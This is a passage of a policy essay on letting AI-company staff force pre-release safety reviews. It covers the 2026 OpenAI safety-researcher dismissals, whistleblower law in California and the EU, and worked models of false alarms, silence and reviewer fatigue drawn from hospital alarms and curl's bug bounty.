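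OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. That access may let them find faults on their own, but like METR's team at Anthropic, they have no announced power to force a review or hold a release.

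Both companies could give the evaluators a modest version of that power without waiting for a law. An employee could confidentially report a specific fault in a safety test to an evaluator, and if the evaluator found the report credible, the company would have to answer in writing before the launch. The evaluator would screen out trivial complaints before they reached the approvers, and the employee would not have to confront the approvers alone.

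## Retaliation: the OpenAI dismissals of 2026 and the law

OpenAI fired three safety researchers about six weeks before it announced its outside assessors. Part of the dispute concerns how the researchers had dealt with outsiders. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

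OpenAI maintains that the researchers mishandled sensitive information. They deny it, and Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The published evidence does not settle who is right.

### What each side says

OpenAI said it had concluded after a "thorough investigation" that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's denial that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations.

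Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave more detail. They addressed this four-page letter to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, among others. Together with their posts on social media, it gives an account of each dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still working out its policies while the investigation was under way.
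- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that he kept his managers informed.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to use the account for recruiting, and says IT staff failed to remove her access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

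Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal also reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which would make any company more anxious about leaks. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

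Disappearing messages can help hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. Some contact with Redwood was also authorised. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had let Redwood and METR in for six days after the Hugging Face break-in. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the researchers passed on and which rules applied at the time. Both sides could be partly right, because if everyone ignores a clear written rule, staff will feel that it has changed when the company suddenly enforces it.

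OpenAI could clear up part of this without revealing secrets. The board's committee could check whether the relevant rules were in force when the three acted, and publish the answer.

### Questions from Congress

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They called them "apparent whistleblowers", which goes further than the evidence. The deadline was 13 November, and it is unclear whether OpenAI replied.

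Constantin reports that the lawmakers also described an earlier warning, citing the New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. If both accounts are accurate, the two employees had found a real weakness but had no way under OpenAI's procedures to force anyone to examine it.

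### Why colleagues may go quiet whatever the reason

When a company fires someone, colleagues seldom see the evidence, so they have to guess which behaviour led to the dismissal. At OpenAI, they could see that all three people worked on safety, that two had investigated an embarrassing incident, and that their work involved outside experts. Someone with a similar job may decide to avoid safety work, investigations of embarrassing incidents and contact with outside experts, even if the actual cause of the dismissals was much narrower.

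Korbak and colleagues wrote that everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their argument would hold even if OpenAI was right to fire them. Wang also warned that those who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next", and that warning may itself frighten people.

Retaliation could cost an employee a lot of money. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from AIWI and another nonprofit, cites self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. At that level, even a 2% chance of losing a year's pay is an expected loss of about $11,000, while the benefit of stopping an unsafe release goes almost entirely to other people. Employees on work visas may also have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

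It is hard to tell how many people at OpenAI have stopped raising concerns. By early October, 394 employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so many were willing to take a public position, but signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than filing a report alone. OpenAI could compare the number of concerns its Compliance team received before and after the dismissals. It could also survey staff anonymously on whether they know how to report a concern and would trust the process. It should publish the response rate too, because the people most afraid to report are probably among the least likely to answer.

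Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help even if every dismissal was justified, since staff would know which contacts they could have without risking their jobs. A right to trigger a safety review avoids the dispute over outside contacts, because the employee who uses it sends nothing outside the company.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

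OpenAI faced an earlier dispute in 2024 over exit agreements that barred departing employees from criticising the company. People who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice that May, after the terms became public.

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI staff published the "right to warn" open letter, which asked AI companies to let researchers raise concerns internally and with the public without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). In July, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's nondisclosure agreements (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI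 to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024).

Five other senators wrote to OpenAI that month. OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and reporting channels, and the senators asked in *Letter to OpenAI* (Office of Senator Brian Schatz) whether the company followed these practices itself.

The fear that may follow a dismissal is harder to fix than the exit agreements were. Critics could read the agreements and object to particular clauses, and OpenAI could cancel them, but a company has no similar way to remove its employees' suspicions about why a colleague left.

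### A false alarm, then no promotion

Most retaliation is probably less visible than a dismissal. Suppose the engineer who found the crashed cyberattack test works in California for a developer that lets any staff member force a safety review. She forces one, and the rerun leaves the model's score well below the threshold. Seven months later, she doesn't get a promotion her colleagues expected. Her manager mentions her judgment but not the review.

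*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide METR published for AI companies' staff, describes the main laws that might help her. The table also includes a version of the case in which she works in Europe.

| Law | Does it cover her? | Does her concern count? | Who has to prove what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if her job includes assessing or managing risk | If she had reasonable cause to see a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | She shows that the review contributed to the decision, then the company must show it would have decided the same anyway |
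| California's general whistleblower law | Yes | If she had reasonable cause to suspect a breach of any law | The same, but the law presumes retaliation within 90 days of a report |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Yes, if EU law governs her contract | If she had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act | She shows that she reported and then suffered harm, and the employer must justify the decision |

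The engineer found the crashes while reading the logs for another reason, so SB 53's special protections may not cover her. Even if they do, she would struggle to argue that she had seen a catastrophic danger, because when a test crashes, nobody knows whether the danger it was checking for exists. SB 53 requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, from specified causes.

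She would do better to argue that the release might have broken the law. SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Until the rerun, the true score could have been above this developer's threshold for extra safeguards. She could therefore have reasonably believed that launching without them would breach the framework, and because of that belief the general law would cover her as well.

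She keeps this protection despite the false alarm, because it depends on what she reasonably believed when she reported. But someone who forces a review only because nobody can explain a number may not have believed that there was a danger or a breach. Lee Lambert, the trainee on the Deepwater Horizon, had that sort of doubt. The law therefore gives the least protection to people who raise early, tentative concerns, which a trigger right is particularly good at collecting. A developer could add an optional box to the form for naming the commitment that the problem might breach. This would strengthen some employees' legal position, and those who left it blank could still force a review.

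### Proving why she lost the promotion

California's rules on proof are fairly favorable to employees. Once the engineer shows that her report probably contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have passed her over anyway. Under SB 53, she can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court can award her legal fees if she wins.

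The 90-day presumption expired four months before the promotion decision. If a company decides promotions once a year and staff report problems evenly through the year, only about a quarter of reports will fall within the 90 days before a decision.

The company could also use the false alarm in its defence. Her manager may honestly think that she exaggerated the importance of the crashes, and assessing an engineer's judgment is part of a manager's job. A developer could avoid this problem by barring promotion panels from considering safety reviews an employee has triggered, unless the reviewer found that the employee had acted in bad faith.

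A developer could check whether the rule works by comparing the promotion rates of staff who force reviews with those of other staff, but with so few cases, only blatant retaliation would show. If twelve people force reviews in a year and a quarter of staff normally win promotion, three of the twelve should be promoted on average. Even without retaliation, there is about a 3% chance that none of them would be, and about a 16% chance that at most one would be.

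### Europe and the federal bill

The engineer would have a stronger case in Europe. Since August 2026, the Whistleblowing Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive lists withholding a promotion as retaliation, and its presumption in the employee's favour has no 90-day limit. She would still have to connect the crashed test to a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and a test that crashed so often might not satisfy that requirement.

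Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how to comply with the act. They promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about severe risks, and the code's definition of retaliation includes negative evaluations. That fits her case well, but she told only her employer, not the authorities. The code separately requires companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk, but without the same detailed promise against retaliation.

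In the United States, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors in every state, including those who report internally, and let them recover double their lost pay.

US law protects employees much less when they report to private outsiders. After the OpenAI dismissals, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI pointed out that California protects reports to the government or within the company, but not to private organisations or the press. Bullock thought this distinction was probably right. Nolan concluded from what was then known that the three researchers were unlikely to legally qualify as whistleblowers. A company that wants staff to report faults to an embedded evaluator, such as METR's team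 at Anthropic, should therefore promise in writing to protect anyone who does.

### When raising concerns is the job

Safety researchers have an additional problem because companies pay them to find faults. Lawyers call what employees say as part of their normal work "duty speech", and Ganz and Koch warn that US states do not protect it consistently. An employer can argue that a tester who reported an alarming result was just doing her job, not whistleblowing. A salesperson who reported the same result might then have better protection than the tester.

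California's general whistleblower law rules out this argument, since it applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job. SB 53's main protections lack that wording, which could matter to someone who reports a danger but no breach of any law. A court would probably protect them anyway, because those protections are for people whose work involves managing risk, and would achieve very little if they excluded everything those people reported as part of that work.

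In states with weaker laws, a trigger right could help by separating formal reports from everyday criticism. A safety researcher may make dozens of critical comments a month in meetings, drafts and chat messages, and would struggle to show later which of them counted as reports. A form requesting a review would record the date, the recipient and the concern.

If a developer copies Virginia Mason and makes reporting a duty as well as a right, staff will find it less awkward to report a colleague's mistake. But the duty also makes reporting part of everyone's job, which could weaken their protection in those states. The developer could solve this by promising in employment contracts to treat every triggered review as a protected report.

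### Anonymous reports

Anonymity makes it harder for managers to punish staff who raise concerns. Under SB 53, a large developer must send monthly updates to risk staff who use its anonymous channel. To use it, they need only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a breach, a lower standard than reasonable cause. Monthly updates are too slow when a launch is days away, so a developer with a trigger right would need a faster channel.

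An anonymous reporter can still answer questions if the system gives them a case number and a private inbox, but a reviewer with 36 hours left may have to wait until the reporter next logs in. The crashed test suits an anonymous report because any reviewer can find the crashes in the logs. A concern based on a conversation, or on a model's odd behaviour in one session, is much harder to examine without talking to the person who noticed it.

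Anonymity also protects people less than it seems to in a small team. If only four people had a reason to open those logs, the manager can make a good guess at who filed the form. The engineer might then be worse off than if she had signed it, because to win a retaliation case she would have to show that the people who refused her promotion knew or suspected she had filed it.

A confidential report avoids much of this. The engineer gives her name to one person outside her management line, who keeps a dated record and relays the reviewer's questions to her without revealing who she is. Ganz and Koch recommend that reporting channels be independent of both executives and the legal team, ideally under the board. The same should apply to the person who holds the names.

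Employees unsure whether a concern is worth reporting can also use Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets them question independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. But staff who have read that OpenAI inspected its researchers' phones may hesitate to contact any outsider, even through a service designed to protect them.

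## A worked calculation: false alarms, silence and tired reviewers

Staff will probably force more reviews if the developer gives them better protection for raising concerns, and many of those reviews will be false alarms. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how often staff are right and how well reviewers cope with the work. AI developers have not published figures on either, so the example below uses invented ones.

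### One hundred releases, five of them unsafe

Suppose a developer makes 100 releases, and five of them are unsafe. In the first design, one approver reads the evidence and can order a full safety review. The approver flags 70% of the unsafe releases and 10% of the safe ones.

In the second design, any of 200 eligible staff can force the same review. Each sees much less than the approver does, so each has only a 2% chance of flagging an unsafe release and a 0.1% chance of flagging a safe one.

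If each of n staff members independently flags a release with probability p, each stays quiet with probability 1 − p, and they all stay quiet with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one person flags the release is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The chance that nobody flags an unsafe release is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, so the group flags 98% of unsafe releases. For a safe release, that chance is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so the group flags 18% of safe releases. The table assumes that a review confirms 90% of real problems and that the approver then stops the release. The fractions are long-run averages.

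| Per 100 releases | One approver | 200 eligible staff |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe releases flagged | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Safe releases flagged (false alarms) | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Total reviews | 13 | 22.1 |
| False alarms as a share of reviews | 73% | 78% |
| Unsafe releases stopped | 3.15 | 4.42 |
| Misses | 1.85 | 0.58 |

Giving more people the right to force a review cuts missed unsafe releases by about two-thirds. About 17 of the 22 resulting reviews are false alarms, but most of the approver's reviews are false alarms too, because unsafe releases are rare. A high share of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that a company has given the right to too many people.

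These results depend heavily on how selective staff are. In the example, each person is 20 times as likely to flag an unsafe release as a safe one, while the approver is only seven times as likely. Staff could plausibly be that selective if they speak up only about things they know well. If they flagged safe releases 0.3% of the time instead of 0.1%, the developer would face about 43 false alarms.

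With the wider right, the group would also still match the approver if seven in ten people who would have spoken up kept quiet, leaving each person with a 0.6% chance of flagging an unsafe release. Silence on that scale occurred among hospital staff in the MERIT trial.

### How much fatigue cancels the benefit

With one approver, most misses are unsafe releases that nobody flags. With 200 eligible staff, someone flags almost every unsafe release, and most of the remaining misses are flagged releases that the reviewers pass. The wider right therefore depends much more on the reviewers to catch unsafe releases.

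Suppose tired reviewers confirm only a share r of real problems. The wider right then stops 4.91 × r unsafe releases, while the approver design stops 3.15. The two are equal when r is about 64%. Below that, the wider right does worse, even though staff flag nearly every unsafe release.

It is easy to imagine reviewers' accuracy falling from 90% to 64%. If a developer introduces the right without hiring reviewers, the existing staff must do 22 reviews in the hours they used to spend on 13, so each review gets about 59% as much time. If accuracy fell in proportion, reviewers would confirm 53% of real problems and stop only 2.6 unsafe releases. Accuracy would probably fall less than that, since the first few hours of a review are usually the most productive, but the developer would still be taking a real risk.

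### The price of delay

The 200 staff cause 7.7 more false alarms than the approver and stop 1.27 more unsafe releases. That is about six extra false alarms for each additional unsafe release stopped, so letting any of them force a review is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm.

Suppose each false alarm delays a launch by two days, and each day costs $5 million. The developer then pays about $61 million for each extra unsafe release it stops. If at least 6% of unsafe releases caused more than $1 billion of damage, SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, the damage avoided would cover the cost of the delays, even without counting deaths or injuries.

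Reviewer fatigue quickly raises the cost of stopping an unsafe release. If tired reviewers confirm 75% of real problems instead of 90%, the developer pays about $145 million for each extra unsafe release it stops. The developer avoids most of this cost when staff raise concerns early in testing.

### What happens when staff share blind spots

The formula's least realistic assumption is that 200 people judge independently. Colleagues talk to one another, and many of them see the same evidence.

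Suppose that staff can notice the fault in only half of the unsafe releases. Each person has a 4% chance of flagging any one of those releases and never flags the rest, so the average is still 2%. The group catches almost every visible fault and none of the hidden ones. It flags about 2.5 of the five unsafe releases, fewer than the approver's 3.5, and adding more people who see the same evidence would not help.

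Shared judgment also reduces false alarms. If staff worry about only a tenth of the safe releases, and each person has a 1% chance of flagging any one of those, false alarms fall from 17 to about 8, because several people flag the same release.

A developer can use both designs. If staff cannot see half the faults, but the approver is as likely to notice those as any others, the approver and staff together flag 4.25 of the five unsafe releases. If staff have no shared blind spots, keeping the approver's reviews alongside theirs would add about eight reviews and stop almost no more unsafe releases. The approver's separate judgment is therefore most valuable for problems that staff cannot see.

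### One signature or two?

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organisations by how they combine the errors of fallible people. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if any one decision-maker accepts it. In a "hierarchy", every level must accept it. If two people each independently accept a project with probability p, a polyarchy accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and a hierarchy with probability p², a difference of 2p(1 − p). Sah and Stiglitz concluded that a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones, so the better structure depends on which error does more harm.

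A trigger right makes reviews easy to start because any one of the 200 staff who hold it can start one, so they form a polyarchy for that decision. It also makes unreviewed releases hard to get through because all 200 have to let the model pass, as in a hierarchy.

An intermediate rule would require at least k of n members to agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analysed committees with this kind of rule in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* and found that k should increase with n, but more slowly.

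In the invented example, requiring two people to flag a release looks much better than letting one person force a review. Staff would still send 4.6 of the five unsafe releases to review, and false alarms would fall from 17 to fewer than 2. This is because an unsafe release attracts four flags on average, while a safe one rarely attracts more than one. A release with exactly one flag would be unsafe only about 2% of the time, compared with 5% for all releases.

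But this result depends almost entirely on independence. If only one engineer opened the logs of the crashed cyberattack test, a two-signature rule would have required that engineer to find a colleague to vouch for something the colleague had not seen. The rule is also more vulnerable to silence. If fear halves each person's chance of flagging an unsafe release, a single-signature rule still catches 87% of unsafe releases, but a two-signature rule catches only 60%. A developer could review every concern that has one signature and give priority to those with two.

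### The unilateralist's curse

Philosophers call the danger of letting any one person act the "unilateralist's curse". Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning people who can each take the same step alone. If each follows their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best for everyone, because one person who overestimates its value is enough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse", in which the winner of an auction may be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

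The curse predicts unnecessary reviews, and the 17 false alarms are an example. How much this matters depends on what one person can do. An unnecessary review takes some days of work, and the approver can still release the model. An unnecessary veto could keep a useful model off the market, and an employee who publishes a dangerous capability by mistake cannot take it back. The curse is therefore a much stronger argument against a veto than against a trigger right.

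Bostrom and colleagues recommend more deference to the group, but the blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that they concede history does not clearly support this advice. A discussion of another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, notes that people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously anyway. In a company, such caution can go too far. An engineer may stay silent, reasoning that if the fault were real, one of the other 199 people would have reported it.

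### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985) modelled this kind of silence in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Suppose N people have all noticed a fault. If at least one reports it, each of them gains b, the value they place on avoiding an unsafe release. Anyone who reports it also bears a burden c, in time, awkwardness or career risk, and c is less than b.

Let q be the probability that any one person stays quiet. Someone who reports the fault gets b − c for certain. Someone who stays quiet gets b unless the other N − 1 people also stay quiet, so their average gain is b(1 − q^(N−1)). If reporting paid better, everyone would report, and if silence paid better, nobody would. In the balanced case the two are equal:

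b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

This simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b, so each person stays quiet with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), as Diekmann (1993) also states. The chance that all N people stay quiet is q^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The table shows the results when reporting costs a fifth of what each person gains, so that c/b is 0.2.

| People who noticed | Chance that a given person reports | Chance that nobody reports |
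|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 20% |

Adding witnesses makes silence more likely, because each person relies more on the others. The earlier formula gives the opposite result because it keeps each person's probability of speaking up fixed as the group grows. Both effects probably operate in practice. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who notices the fault, but each person who notices it may feel less responsible.

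As the group grows, the chance that nobody reports approaches c/b. Lowering the personal cost of reporting therefore helps much more than adding witnesses. If retaliation raised c/b to 0.5, about half of the faults that everyone had noticed would go unreported. If the cost exceeded the benefit, nobody in the model would report.

People do not calculate this neatly, and experimenters have not consistently found that larger groups stay silent more often. *Let George Do It* notes that many large groups have overcome free-riding. The model also leaves out timing. Weesie's *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (1994) analysed people who can watch one another and wait for someone else to go first, while the delay harms everyone. If the engineer with the crashed test waits an afternoon for someone else to report it, the delay could make a report useless.

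### Alarms in intensive care

The best-known evidence that false alarms wear people down comes from hospital monitors. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but staff heard 187 alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

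Specially trained nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among 168 alarms that correctly detected a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

The study didn't measure how nurses responded to alarms, but Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 case in which a monitor repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before a patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing it, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

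Newer work gives similar figures. *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* puts the share of intensive care alarms that are false at 72% to 99%. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses ignore alarms or turn them off inappropriately.

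An AI developer with 22 reviews per 100 releases would have a different form of this problem. Written concerns would arrive every few weeks, too rarely for a reviewer to stop noticing them as a nurse can with a sound that comes every few minutes. The greater danger is that each concern takes days to examine, which makes the open-source project curl a closer comparison.

### How curl ran out of reviewers

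curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw, and from 2019 the project paid rewards for genuine ones. The rewards led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000, according to Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Then people began using AI to write plausible reports about flaws that did not exist. The share of reports that proved genuine fell from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025.

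Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours. With 5% of reports identifying a genuine vulnerability, the team spent 30 to 240 hours of work per vulnerability found. At 15%, it would have spent 10 to 80 hours.

curl tried several ways to discourage bad reports. According to the news site LWN, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Those he banned could simply open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. curl ended the rewards on 31 January 2026.

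Reports fell at first, but from March they came faster than ever and were much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that the genuine share had returned to 15% to 16%, with about twice as many reports as in 2025. This was harder to manage because the team could not dismiss accurate reports. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, said in an October talk that each report took hours to days and that better ones took longer. A developer that screens out careless concerns may therefore still have too few reviewers for the good ones.

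In July 2026 the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports except from customers with support contracts, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The break revived the maintainers, and the flood of reports they feared on reopening did not come. The first week brought seven reports, one of them genuine, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 8 August 2026. Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited from the pause. By late October, the team was getting about ten reports a day.

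curl's reviewers have also put off work just before releases, when an AI developer would most need it done. They stopped assessing reports for a few days before a release in September, according to Stenberg's email of 5 September 2026. In December they postponed 25 new findings until after a release due four days later, as Stenberg's email of 5 December 2026 explains. All 25 were of low severity, so this was probably sensible for curl. But a review forced before an AI model's release is of little use if the reviewers open it afterwards.

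The comparison with curl is limited because its reporters are mostly strangers who lose little by being wrong, while employees have to face their colleagues the next day. An AI developer is therefore probably more likely to get too few reports than too many. That could change if staff use AI agents to search test logs for faults. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI.

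### Testing the remedies

The next table applies four possible remedies to the 200-person example. The effects of triage and written grounds are invented, and the other two rows follow from the formulas. Every row assumes that reviewers confirm 90% of the real problems that reach them.

| Remedy | Unsafe releases fully reviewed | False alarms fully reviewed | Unsafe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
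| None | 4.9 | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Triage rejects 80% of false alarms and 5% of real problems | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Written grounds halve flags on safe releases and cut each person's flags on unsafe ones by a fifth | 4.8 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Only 100 staff are eligible | 4.3 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Two people must flag a release | 4.6 | 1.7 | 4.1 |

**Triage** leaves about eight full reviews, fewer than the approver's 13. The wider right would still stop more unsafe releases than the approver unless triage wrongly rejected more than 29% of the real problems. curl's experience suggests that a short check can settle many cases. Stenberg writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the team could quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions below high severity. From late October, curl moved these reports to a public tracker, where outsiders can help assess them. If the team decides that a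 report has no security implications, anyone with a convincing argument can get the team to reconsider (Stenberg, *Scrutinize our assessments*, 2026). An AI developer cannot discuss an unreleased model in public, but it could let employees contest rejections in the same way.

Time limits stop a concern from sitting in a queue, but they do not add reviewers. If a developer's 22 reviews fell at random over a year, two or more would start in the same week three or four times, and a second reviewer on call would help in those weeks. The developer must also decide what happens when time runs out. Overloaded reviewers will miss problems if the release then goes ahead automatically, and will cause long delays if it waits indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to keep the hold until the approver either extends it or lifts it in writing, with a reason.

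**Written grounds** can be brief. curl now asks people to explain the problem in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-generated text. The engineer with the crashed test could write two sentences and attach the log. Staff should not have to provide proof, or people with doubts like Lee Lambert's on the Deepwater Horizon will stay silent. The table also makes this remedy look better than it is, because it assumes that someone else will usually report what one person does not. When only one person has seen each fault, deterring a fifth of reports means missing a fifth of the faults.

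**A named person on duty** addresses the volunteer's dilemma. Diekmann notes that the game also has outcomes in which exactly one person acts, but that people usually cannot reach them without coordination. A duty rota provides that coordination. If the developer names one engineer to read the logs of each important test and report anything odd, that engineer cannot assume that somebody else will do it. Other staff should keep their right to force a review, since the named person may miss something, though they may rely on that person too much.

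**Limiting who is eligible** saves work once the group is large. In the example, extending the right from 200 people to 1,000 would, per 100 releases, add 43 false alarms and catch less than 0.1 more unsafe releases. With 100 eligible staff, the developer would need about as many reviews as with one approver and would stop 3.9 unsafe releases instead of 3.15. But the choice of people matters more than their number. A hundred people from one department share blind spots, so a developer should choose people who see different evidence, including the contractors who run its tests.

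A developer could also limit each person to one open review at a time. In October 2026, curl cut the number of proposed code changes each contributor may have open to two, according to Stenberg's email of 24 October. In the invented example, the 200 staff raise about 39 flags over 100 releases, or one for every five people, so the limit would rarely stop a careful employee. It would also keep someone with a grudge from filing ten at once.
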